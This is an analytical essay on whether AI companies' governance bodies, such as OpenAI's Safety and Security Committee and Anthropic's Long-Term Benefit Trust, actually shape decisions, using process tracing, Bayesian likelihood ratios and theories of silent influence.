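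OpenAI has been less willing to admit that anything changed. Ten days after the announcement, its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in answer to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. Their letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), called it "just not true" that the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Ricks and Liu hold that where no other outcome was plausible, there was no real choice to explain, so if the lawyers meant that control was never in doubt, nobody deserves credit for saving it. But the lawyers were writing in the present tense, after the announcement, so their denial doesn't show that control had never been in doubt. They also wrote that the nonprofit's board "decided this month" that the nonprofit would remain in control, which the board would not have needed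 to do in May if it had settled the matter in December, when it announced the restructuring.

In OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2025), the board's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that "we made the decision" after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fortune (2025) reported that Taylor and Altman both attributed the decision to the board. That is good evidence that the board made the decision, but not that it restrained management, which would require managers who wanted to continue with the original plan and directors who refused. Altman is himself a director, and he presented the new plan to employees with enthusiasm. The board was also in charge when OpenAI first announced the restructuring.

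State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI credited both offices in the announcement, in Altman's letter to employees and in the lawyers' letter. OpenAI had reason to flatter them while they were reviewing its plans, and the word "after" gives only the order of events. But it could have left them out if it wanted to look as if it had acted freely. I think the officials probably contributed to the decision.

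It is harder to say whether the decision would have gone the other way without the officials. In the worked example, the committee refused whether or not the regulator was ready. If OpenAI's board dropped its plan because it expected the officials to object, the equation for the board's decision must include their readiness, and without that readiness the board would have kept the original plan. The officials would then be a cause even by Hume's rule, though they ordered nothing. If the directors changed their minds for their own reasons, and the officials would have blocked the plan a month later, the case is one of preemption and the board is the cause. The public would have seen the same announcement in both cases. Board papers from March and April could distinguish them if they show whether the directors were still working on the original plan when the officials raised their concerns.

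The agreements of October 2025 don't settle this, because they came five months later and the nonprofit's control was by then OpenAI's own proposal. They are much better evidence for the narrower claim that the officials obtained a rule about what directors may consider. In May the lawyers told Bonta that the new corporation's directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects. Under the October agreements, the directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain considers this the most important of the twenty concessions. The earlier position is in writing, which is rare, and investors had no obvious reason to ask for the change. The lawyers did warn that details remained to be determined, so OpenAI might have adopted the rule unprompted, but the claim that the officials obtained it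 is the best supported of all the claims about the restructuring.

**Campaigners.** The petition that the lawyers were answering dates from April 9, and SiliconANGLE reported that former OpenAI employees also petitioned both attorneys general that month. OpenAI wrote that it had heard from "civic leaders", but it may not have meant the petitioners. In April it had set up a commission to advise on its charitable work, whose members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, and its lawyers complained that the petition's arguments echoed those of competitors. The campaigners were asking the officials to act, so proof that the officials moved the board would not be evidence against the campaigners' influence. It could even be evidence for it if the petitions shaped what the officials asked for, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

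**Litigation.** Elon Musk was already suing to stop the restructuring. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention his lawsuit, but this proves little, because OpenAI was unlikely to credit Musk. Its lawyers accused him of a campaign of harassment ten days later. Fortune thought OpenAI wanted to get rid of all its critics at once, including Musk. If so, it failed with Musk, whose case went to trial in 2026. California had meanwhile refused to let him sue on the state's behalf, so the lawsuit and the officials' review were at least formally separate, and both could have pushed the board in the same direction. The lawsuit may have contributed to the decision, but the record doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

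**Investors.** The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's unusual structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changing that structure soon. This explains why OpenAI gave up the cap on investors' returns and moved to ordinary stock. Investors had no evident wish to keep the nonprofit in charge, but they accepted it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes Altman as saying that the compromise worked well enough for investors that they were "happy to continue to fund us". Their consent may well have been a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause by Wright's test, but nobody would credit them with preserving the nonprofit's control.

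### Credit for a result that would have come anyway

The investors' case shows that being a cause is different from deserving credit. Credit also depends on what a body was trying to do and what it risked. A committee that refuses to approve a dangerous model, against management's wishes, has done its job even if a regulator would have stepped in the next day. The refusal is not ratification, since management did not want to wait, and it is at most an intervention that made one day's difference. A fair report would state that the committee stopped the launch and that the regulator would have stopped it anyway.

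A committee deserves less credit for refusing approval if its members had heard that the regulator was drafting an order and refused so that they would be seen to act first. The regulator would then have caused the refusal. Because the refusal came before the order, the dates alone would make the committee look independent, so an investigator should ask what its members knew about the regulator's plans.

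Discounting every cause that had a backup would imply that nobody who opposed OpenAI's original plan had any effect, because for each of them, the others would have been enough. Testing the causes together avoids this problem. If the officials, the campaigners and Musk had all kept quiet, the nonprofit would probably no longer control OpenAI. Taylor's statement that the decision came after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices also suggests this. That supports crediting outside pressure as a whole, but there is no agreed way to divide the credit.

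For someone deciding whether a safety committee is worth having, its effect on future decisions matters more than its effect on a past one. Suppose that, out of 100 dangerous models, the committee would object to 90 and a regulator, judging independently, would object to 80. If either objection is enough to stop a model, together they would stop about 98. Both would object to about 72, so four in five of the committee's objections would make no difference. Yet abolishing the committee would let through about 18 more dangerous models. This calculation assumes that the two bodies make their mistakes separately. If both rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to miss the same models, and the committee will add far fewer than 18.

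## Putting numbers on the evidence

Labels such as "hoop" and "smoking gun" describe kinds of evidence, but not how to weigh different pieces together. Suppose a manager's private message blaming the committee for a delay is strong evidence that the committee caused it, while a budget, a draft announcement and two witnesses each weakly suggest that management had already decided to wait. Bayes' rule can combine all five if someone estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

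### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is simplest when it compares two explanations by their odds. If an explanation has a 20 percent chance of being right and its only rival has 80 percent, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence changes them like this:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are what an investigator believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what she should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 give 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 percent.

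The longer form of the rule gives the probability of an explanation H after evidence E as P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E), the probability of finding the evidence whichever explanation is right, is the awkward term, but it is the same for both explanations. It therefore cancels when an investigator divides one result by the other, which leaves the odds form.

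Counting cases shows why the formula works. Imagine 100 formal requests for delay, of which 20 moved the launch date and 80 came after management had already planned the delay. An investigator checks what the launch calendar showed the day before each request. In 18 of the 20 cases where the request moved the date, the calendar showed an earlier launch. In the other 80 cases it should have shown the later date, but in about 7 of them nobody had updated it. Of the 25 requests with an earlier date in the calendar, 18 moved the launch, which is a little over 70 percent. The formula gives the same answer. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The earlier date appears in 90 percent of the first group and about 9 percent of the second, a likelihood ratio of roughly 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.5, or a probability of 71 percent.

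The same arithmetic applies when investigators look for evidence and don't find it. If the calendar already showed the later date, the ratio would be 10 percent divided by 91 percent, or 0.11, and the probability would fall from 20 percent to under 3 percent. Even vivid evidence leaves the probability unchanged if its ratio is 1.

### Four tests on one scale

In Collier's table of the four tests, certainty and uniqueness are yes-or-no properties. In a note he added in 2019, Collier credits the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with a method for treating them as matters of degree, and cites Andrew Bennett's work for a summary. Certainty is measured by how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and uniqueness by how improbable it is if the claim is false. The figures below are illustrative, and the last two columns start from a 20 percent chance that the claim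 is true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing | 20% becomes, if found | 20% becomes, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 | 28% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 10 | 0.82 | 71% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 | 83% | 1% |

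Passing the hoop test supports the claim only slightly more than passing the straw-in-the-wind test, but failing it nearly rules the claim out. The smoking-gun test is the opposite, since passing it strongly supports the claim and failing it does little harm. The two tests are related because, when a true claim almost always produces a piece of evidence, the absence of that evidence is a smoking gun for the rival claim.

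There is no natural boundary between the rows. If the hoop evidence turned up in only 5 percent of cases where the claim was false, instead of 60 percent, the test would be doubly decisive. Mahoney's point that some hoop tests are harder than others is about this column, the chance of finding the evidence when the claim is false. For the SSC's routine briefings, the chance might be 98 percent if the claim is true and 95 percent if it is false, a ratio of only 1.03.

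No row reaches 0 or 100 percent either. A failed hoop test would rule out a claim completely only if nothing else could explain the missing evidence, but a search can overlook a document or a clerk can misdate it. The ratio is therefore very small instead of zero, and other evidence, if strong enough, could raise the claim's probability again.

The rule can also be used backwards to check whether someone's confidence is justified. If someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that the committee had caused a delay, then became 95 percent sure after reading a press release that credited it, they moved from odds of 0.25 to odds of 19. That is justified only if the press release was 76 times as likely to credit the committee if it had caused the delay as if it had not, and few people would defend that figure.

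Long chains of multiplication are hard to follow, so Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend a logarithmic scale like the decibels used for sound, which lets the investigator add instead of multiply. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and a ratio of one half is about minus 3. Three decibels is roughly the smallest change in loudness that most people notice, and a ratio of 2 should likewise change an investigator's mind only a little.

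### Where a prior comes from

A prior is the probability given to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, so the posterior from one document becomes the prior for the next. The usual advice is to base the first prior on how often the claim has been true in similar cases.

Records of what boards do in private are rare, but *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed, and management gave them a single option to consider on 99 percent of issues. But they asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues, and took some initiative of their own on about 8 percent. In 63 percent of meetings, the directors did at least one of these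 two things or did not vote with the chief executive.

The 2.5 percent figure is the wrong prior probability that an SSC request changed a release, because it is a share of all issues, and most issues that reach a board are routine. Suppose a safety committee considers 1,000 matters and formally requests a delay in 25 of them. The 2.5 percent is the share of matters that led to a request. The prior for a known request depends on how many of the 25 moved a date, and that number could be 1 or 24 without changing the 2.5 percent.

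The mistake has a large effect because odds of 1 to 39 are so low that even the launch calendar, with its ratio of 10, would raise the probability only to about 20 percent. The critic would have assumed the conclusion from the start and would then describe the documents as unconvincing. A supporter who started from 63 percent would make the opposite mistake, since that figure includes meetings where directors only asked for an update.

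In the study, open disagreement with a chief executive was rare at eleven Israeli companies with a government shareholder. If it is as rare at OpenAI, the committee probably made some of its formal requests with management's agreement. But these companies are very different from a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the minutes cannot show what directors and managers settled before the meeting.

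OpenAI's delays are a closer comparison. In the summer of 2025 the company twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, the second delay came a week before the planned launch, when Altman wrote on July 12 that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. The account does not mention the SSC. Neither does CBS News's account of the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, in which the company's head of safety systems described an "extremely high bar" for releases. These omissions don't prove that the committee was uninvolved, and the 2025 delay could be one of the two that it requested. Still, OpenAI's managers do sometimes hold back models for safety reasons that they present as their own.

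They also have many people to tell them when to do so. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to reporters Lopatto and Field (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain calls this framing concerning, which may read too much into the remark, since Taylor was answering a question about research staff. But Taylor's remark fits a company in which staff usually find a problem before four part-time directors hear of it.

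For these reasons, a cautious reader might think that when the SSC formally requests a delay, management has already planned it in four out of five cases. That gives prior odds of 1 to 4, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Another reader might judge the odds to be even, because every launch has money at stake and they doubt that managers would volunteer to wait.

### Kolter's testimony

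On May 12, 2026, Kolter told the court in Musk v. Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, paraphrases him as also saying that the committee met no pushback when it exercised its authority. Kolter did not identify the two models in the published extract, and nobody has disclosed when or why the committee made the requests.

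People have already drawn stronger conclusions than his testimony supports. Lopatto and Field reported the words "formally requested", but claimed in the heading that the committee had formally delayed releases. Not For Private Gain cites the testimony as its reason for rating OpenAI "compliant" with the provision that lets the SSC require a halt. That is reasonable for a group checking whether the power exists and has been used, but it doesn't help establish whether the requests changed a release date.

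Either a request moved the launch date, or it endorsed a delay that management had already planned. The prior already assumes that the committee made the request, so using that fact as evidence would count it twice. The remaining evidence in the testimony is that Kolter presented the requests as examples of the committee using its power. He would be somewhat more likely to do that if they had changed something, but a chair would be proud of them in either case. An illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the request having moved the date seems generous enough.

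"No pushback" counts against the claim that the committee's request moved the launch date. Managers who lose a date they wanted to keep will usually argue, while managers who had already planned to wait have nothing to argue about. If there would be no pushback in 40 percent of cases where the request moved the date and 80 percent of cases where it endorsed a planned delay, the ratio is 0.5. No pushback is still consistent with the claim, since it could mean that management respects the committee's authority. But evidence consistent with a claim can make it less likely if it fits the rival explanation better.

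The third piece of evidence is a hypothetical launch calendar, dated the day before one of the requests, that shows an earlier release date than the actual one. Its ratio would be 10, as in the example of the 100 requests. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Ratio | Starting at 1 to 4 | Starting at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the request itself | | 20% | 50% |
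| Kolter presents the requests as uses of the committee's power | 1.5 | 27% | 60% |
| He reports no pushback | 0.5 | 16% | 43% |
| A dated calendar shows an earlier launch | 10 | 65% | 88% |

For the cautious reader, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.375, then to 0.1875, and to 1.875 once the calendar is included. Kolter's testimony lowers that reader's confidence from 20 to 16 percent and the other reader's from 50 to 43 percent. These changes are so small that his testimony should hardly affect the argument about whether the requests mattered.

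The calendar would move both readers above 50 percent, though they would still disagree. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would bring the cautious reader to 95 percent and the other to 99, so their different starting points would hardly matter. If the calendar instead showed that the date had moved before the request, the cautious reader would drop to about 2 percent and the other to about 8. The calendar is therefore worth requesting whichever answer someone hopes to find.

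The 16 percent applies to one request, but the statement "the SSC has delayed a release" is true if either of the two requests moved a date. If the two cases were independent, the chance of at least one would be 29 percent. They are probably not independent, since the same committee dealt with the same managers, and managers who had planned one delay before hearing from the committee may well have planned the other. On these assumptions, the chance that the statement is true is between 16 and 29 percent.

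A third explanation would make the calendar weaker evidence that the committee changed the date. If managers moved the date only because of an alarming test result that week, the calendar from the day before would also show the earlier launch. The calendar is equally likely under that explanation and the committee explanation, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the two were equally probable before the calendar turned up, each would have a probability of about 39 percent afterward, and the planned delay would have about 21 percent. The 65 percent figure for the committee explanation holds only if the test results have already been ruled out, which requires records of when they arrived.

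### A witness with a stake

The likelihood ratio for testimony depends on who is testifying. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), the lawsuit's central fight was over whether Altman or Musk could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. OpenAI, a defendant, benefited from evidence that an independent committee had delayed models. Kolter has a personal stake too. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he is the only person besides Attorney General Rob Bonta named in California's agreement with OpenAI, so it would reflect directly on him if the committee turned out to make no difference.

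There are also reasons to trust him. He testified under oath, and he does not appear on Not For Private Gain's list of the six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. He could have made a stronger claim, for example that a request had stopped a launch against management's wishes, and his cautious phrase "sort of formally requested" doesn't sound like exaggeration.

A witness's interest reduces the ratio because an interested witness may give the same answer whatever happened. A disinterested observer might describe the requests as real uses of power 60 percent of the time if they had moved the date, and 10 percent of the time if they had only endorsed a planned delay, which gives a ratio of 6. If there is an even chance that a witness in Kolter's position would describe them that way regardless, the probabilities become 80 percent and 55 percent, and the ratio falls to about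 1.5. The witness need not be lying, since a committee chair may sincerely remember a request as more important than it was.

The same reasoning applies to "no pushback". OpenAI benefits if its managers and directors appear to get along, so a director might report no pushback even after an argument. The group's paraphrase is also loose enough to cover a meeting where managers argued for an hour and then complied. A skeptic about this evidence might therefore raise its ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, which would move the cautious reader's estimate from 16 to 23 percent before counting the calendar, and from 65 to 75 percent after.

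The jury's verdict can't settle how far to trust him. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman because Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of OpenAI's safety record was right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each one measures what a piece of evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Many articles have repeated Kolter's statement about the two requests. Counting five such articles separately, at a ratio of 1.5 each, would give a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise a 20 percent prior to 65 percent. The launch calendar produced the same result in the table, but these five articles all rest on one statement. Each article after the first has a ratio of 1, because it would repeat the quotation whether or not the requests had moved a date. At most, the repetition makes it more certain that Kolter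 made the statement.

Company documents are often copied from each other as well. A launch calendar and a booking of computing capacity may look like separate evidence of an earlier date, but if the person who made the booking took the date from the calendar, a stale entry would produce both. The booking might have a ratio of 5 on its own but only 1.2 once the calendar is known. The cautious reader would then go from 65 percent to 69, while multiplying by the full 5 would wrongly give 90.

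Kolter's two statements are not independent of each other either. If he wanted to present the committee as both powerful and welcome, he would have made both. The ratio for "no pushback" should therefore be estimated for a witness who has just presented the requests as real uses of power, which is harder than estimating it for a stranger who reports that nobody objected.

It helps to look for evidence from people who had different reasons for writing things down. A launch notice sent to Microsoft, for example, is written to help a reseller prepare, not to describe the SSC. It also helps to look for evidence that bears on different rival explanations. After three documents showing that management had not planned the delay, a fourth adds little, but a single record of when the test results arrived could rule out an explanation that the others don't address.

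### The case against the arithmetic

Zaks, whose work on rival explanations is cited earlier, has also criticized this approach. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021) examines four of its supporters' claims: that it allows causal inference from research that moves back and forth between evidence and hypotheses, that the order in which researchers weigh the evidence doesn't matter, that it deals fully with rival explanations, and that it guards against confirmation bias and hypotheses invented to fit the facts. Zaks found the approach a useful framework for this back-and-forth research, but concluded that, as it then stood, it introduced more bias than it removed.

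Her concern about rival explanations applies to the SSC. The calculation for Kolter's testimony assumed that a request either moved the date or endorsed a planned delay, but both can be partly true. Management may have planned to wait one week, and the committee may have asked for three. Suppose a log of the launch calendar shows that the date moved once before the request and again after it. That log is unlikely under either explanation alone, perhaps 5 percent if only the request moved the date and 10 percent if management planned the whole delay. An analyst who considers only those two explanations will find a ratio of 0.5 and conclude that the request probably changed nothing. But this is the log we would expect if the request lengthened a planned delay.

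Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defending the method's treatment of rivals and arguing that it can handle more than two at once. If two causes can operate together, the researcher writes down three mutually exclusive explanations, one for each cause alone and one for the combination. For the SSC, the priors might be 20 percent for the request alone, 60 percent for the planned delay alone, and 20 percent for a planned delay that the request lengthened. If the calendar log has a 60 percent probability under the third explanation, the three end up at about 5, 32 and 63 percent, so the correct explanation is now the most probable.

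This is a good answer to the logical objection, but the researcher has to think of a combination before giving it a probability, because Bayes' rule doesn't generate explanations. Three possible causes, alone and in every combination, make seven explanations, and each needs its own estimate for every piece of evidence. Few people could make that many guesses carefully, so in practice an investigator has to decide which combinations are worth considering, and that decision is not part of the calculation.

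The order in which the evidence is considered doesn't change the combined likelihood ratio, since 1.5 × 0.5 × 10 gives 7.5 in any sequence. But order can affect the ratios researchers assign. An investigator who has seen the calendar may find the "no pushback" testimony less damaging and change its ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 without saying so. One safeguard is to have someone who has not seen the calendar estimate the ratio for the testimony.

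The dispute over hypotheses invented after the fact is harder to settle. Collier notes that Fairfield and Charman used Bayesian reasoning in 2019 to justify the back-and-forth that process tracers already practice. In their view, the evidence itself can suggest a new explanation, as long as its prior reflects how plausible it was without that evidence. Suppose a critic sees the earlier date in the calendar and proposes that managers had secretly decided to wait but left the old date in place to fool their own staff. This explanation fits the calendar perfectly, but hardly anyone would have given it even a 1 percent chance beforehand. A ratio of 10 does not count against it, but is too small to make it likely when its prior is so low. The weakness of this approach is that the critic who invented the explanation also chooses its prior, after seeing the calendar.

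Dowding's complaint that probability in process tracing is a metaphor unless researchers measure something fairly applies to every table above. Fairfield and Charman themselves caution that nobody can specify these probabilities unambiguously. They value explicit numbers partly because they show where two scholars disagree. In the SSC's case, the two readers agree about all the evidence and differ only over how often managers delay a launch unprompted. They could argue about that without arguing about Kolter's honesty.

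Some of the numbers could also be measured instead of guessed. The calendar's ratio of 10 rests on a guess that the old date stays in the calendar only 9 percent of the time after management has decided to wait. OpenAI could take twenty past delays that no committee requested, find the day management decided on each, and count how often the calendar still showed the old date the next morning. If it did in six of the twenty, the ratio would fall from 10 to 3, and the cautious reader would reach only 36 percent even with the calendar evidence.

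## Influence without open disagreement

Refusals, letters and moved launch dates are signs of a clash between a governance body and management, but a good safety committee may rarely need one. If managers know that the SSC will refuse any model without outside testing, they will arrange the testing before they ask for approval. The committee then approves the release at its first meeting, and the launch date never moves. An investigator who looks only for a clash would conclude that the committee merely ratified management's decision, even though nobody would have arranged the testing without the committee.

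In 1937, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. People foresee how someone with influence over them will react and adjust their plans in advance. For example, a minister who expects parliament to reject a bill doesn't introduce it. This influence is hard to observe because it produces no orders or open disagreement.

The committee took no action, so it did not intervene, but it still had influence because managers knew its view. Claims about silent influence therefore need their own definition and tests.

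### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related argument in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), aimed at Dahl and others who studied power by looking at who won actual disputes. They held that power has a second face, which people use when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing university policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, expect no one to support him, or believe that the university would shelve any reform he proposed. The minutes would show no disagreement about the policy.

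Either the committee or management can control what reaches the agenda. A safety committee has this power when a product team abandons a plan because it expects the committee to object, and managers have it when they decide which models are important enough for the committee to see. The eleven Israeli companies whose managers gave their boards a single option on 99 percent of issues could be examples of either, since the managers may have withheld the alternatives or dropped the ones that directors disliked.

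Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) offers a definition that covers both cases. For Nagel, someone has power over an outcome when that person's preferences about the outcome help to cause it, whether or not the person does anything. The sentence with slots then becomes:

*Had governance body B wanted something different, management would have done X rather than Y at time t.*

Dahl's subtraction also works with preferences instead of acts. Suppose a developer makes ten releases while its directors are known to want outside testing, and nine include it. It makes ten similar releases under directors who don't care about testing, and five include it. The estimated influence of the directors' preference is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4, even if no director ever objected to anything.

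Under Nagel's definition, a committee that behaves like Dahl's chameleon has no influence, because its preferences match management's plan without causing it. If managers choose the committee's members for sharing their views, the committee's preferences will match the company's decisions, but only because management determined both. The drawback of this definition is that investigators have to find out what the committee wanted without inferring it from what the company did.

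A record without disputes is therefore weak evidence of a body's influence. Managers may plan around the body's objections, the body may approve everything, or it may object often and lose. Suppose these three possibilities are equally probable at first, and a year without a recorded dispute has a 90 percent chance under each of the first two and a 30 percent chance under the third. After one such year, the first two rise to about 43 percent each and the third falls to about 14 percent. The likelihood ratio between the first two is 1, so even ten such years wouldn't help distinguish them.

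### What silent influence would leave behind

The claim passes a hoop test only if the managers who made the plan had some idea of what the body wanted and some reason to care. If the people drafting a launch plan had never heard the committee's views on testing, they can't have been anticipating those views.

The best evidence would be a draft that managers changed before submitting it, with a note giving the body's expected view as the reason. For example, one version of a release plan might allow two weeks for testing and the next four, with a margin comment that the committee would never accept two. This is close to a smoking gun, though a manager who wanted four weeks himself might mention the committee only to win an argument with the sales team. Investigators should also check whether the committee would really have refused. If its members would have accepted two weeks, the plan changed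 because of the committee's reputation, which may have come from members who left years ago.

Dropped proposals are harder to find because nobody submits them, but they might survive in product plans or withdrawn requests for computing capacity. Staff drop ideas for many reasons, so a dropped proposal is only straw-in-the-wind evidence of influence unless someone recorded why it was dropped. The evidence is much stronger if the same staff revive the idea as soon as a strict director leaves.

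Timing can also be evidence of influence. If a company began preparing safety reports for a committee only after the committee gained the power to halt a release, the power probably prompted the work. This test works poorly for OpenAI's SSC, because Kolter thought the October 2025 agreements largely confirmed its existing authority. The agreements also gave two attorneys general a reason to watch OpenAI, so staff may have been preparing for them rather than for the committee.

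Investigators can compare matters that the body reviews with matters that it doesn't. The political scientist Matthew Crenson made a comparison of this kind between two neighboring Indiana steel cities in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). The cities had similar pollution, but East Chicago acted against it in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had long kept the issue from coming up in Gary, without the company having to campaign against it.

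For an AI developer, the equivalent might be to compare models for public release, which a committee reviews, with models for internal use, which it may not review. If engineers test both equally carefully, the committee is probably not the reason for their care. If they test public models more carefully, the committee may be the reason, but they may also be more careful because a public model could harm more people, so the comparison is fair only for models with similar risks.

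Some silent influence also comes from a body's questions rather than from the expectation that it will refuse. For example, the SSC's requests for information delayed a model. Those requests at least leave a date and a list of questions.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's case for its Long-Term Benefit Trust has always relied on directors anticipating what the trustees might do. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public interest against stockholders' returns, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company created the Trust to provide that accountability and give directors an incentive to balance the two interests. A director who knows that the trustees can remove her has a reason to consider what they want, even if they never remove anybody.

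Influence through the choice of directors depends on four conditions. The trustees have to choose someone who would not otherwise have joined the board. That director has to want something that another director would not have wanted. Her vote, or management's expectation of it, has to affect the board's position, and the board's position has to affect what the company does. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be only a 24 percent chance that all four held.

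The first link is hard to verify. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out which directors the company was counting. It had credited the Trust with appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, but not Chris Liddell, who joined in February. Kingston came to think the fourth director was more likely to be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, than Liddell. If he is right, the majority depended on a member of management. Kreps left on May 22, which by Kingston's count left the board split three to three.

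Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a Trust with less power over the board than the word "majority" suggests. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees elect three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, among whom the founders hold most of the votes, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. The trustees can therefore remove only three directors on their own, so the threat of removal, on which Anthropic's argument depends, doesn't extend to a majority of the board.

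Anticipated reactions can also restrain the Trust. If the trustees expect the nominating committee to reject an outspoken critic of the company, they may propose someone milder. The record would then show a nomination and a consent, but no disagreement. A list of the people the trustees considered and dropped, with their reasons, would show whether this had happened.

Management also has some influence over who the trustees are. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him this might help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. On Nagel's definition, the founders' role makes agreement between the Trust and the company weak evidence that the Trust caused anything.

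Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job affected what he did as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to oppose it, which is another possible explanation for a record that shows no open disagreement.

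### From director to decision

A director the Trust chose may behave no differently from one investors would have chosen. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs Novartis, and Liddell worked in the Trump White House. Many large companies would like to have them as directors, so their presence on the board doesn't show that the Trust wanted something investors did not. Kingston worries that the trustees, who then included a health executive, a national security expert and the economist Ben Bernanke, had little expertise in the risk of losing control of AI.

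Directors may also have financial interests that trustees lack. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but Hastings has 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he established has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The fund's shares would not enrich him personally. Still, a supporter of the Trust can't assume that its directors are as financially detached from the company as the trustees are.

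Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, where a director's views on safety are most likely to matter. The committee's votes are not public. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If the board doesn't vote on releases, the Trust can't influence them through directors' votes, and its influence would have to come from advice or from managers' expectations.

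When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as advising the board and leadership as well as selecting directors. A trustee can call the chief executive directly, so this advice doesn't have to go through the directors the Trust appoints. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the Trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. After the filing, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* described the Trust as exercising its power by electing and removing directors, and as unable to dismiss the chief executive directly.

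At the start of April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations. It cited the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws and promised "highly robust safeguards" before any wide release, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. If Anthropic's own count is right, directors appointed by the Trust were not yet a majority, so they can't have imposed the limit by their votes alone. Managers might have acted early because they expected such a majority, but the security risk also gave them an obvious reason to be careful.

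In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). It is weak evidence that Anthropic became less cautious after the Trust gained its majority, which would be the opposite of what silent influence predicts, because the company had had two months to work on its safeguards and, by Kingston's count, the majority had already lapsed.

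The other decision concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The version in force until February 2026 required the board to consult the Trust when approving changes. That month, Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. If the consultation took place, the Trust passes the hoop test of knowing about the change in time to influence it. But a duty to consult doesn't show that the trustees' views changed the text.

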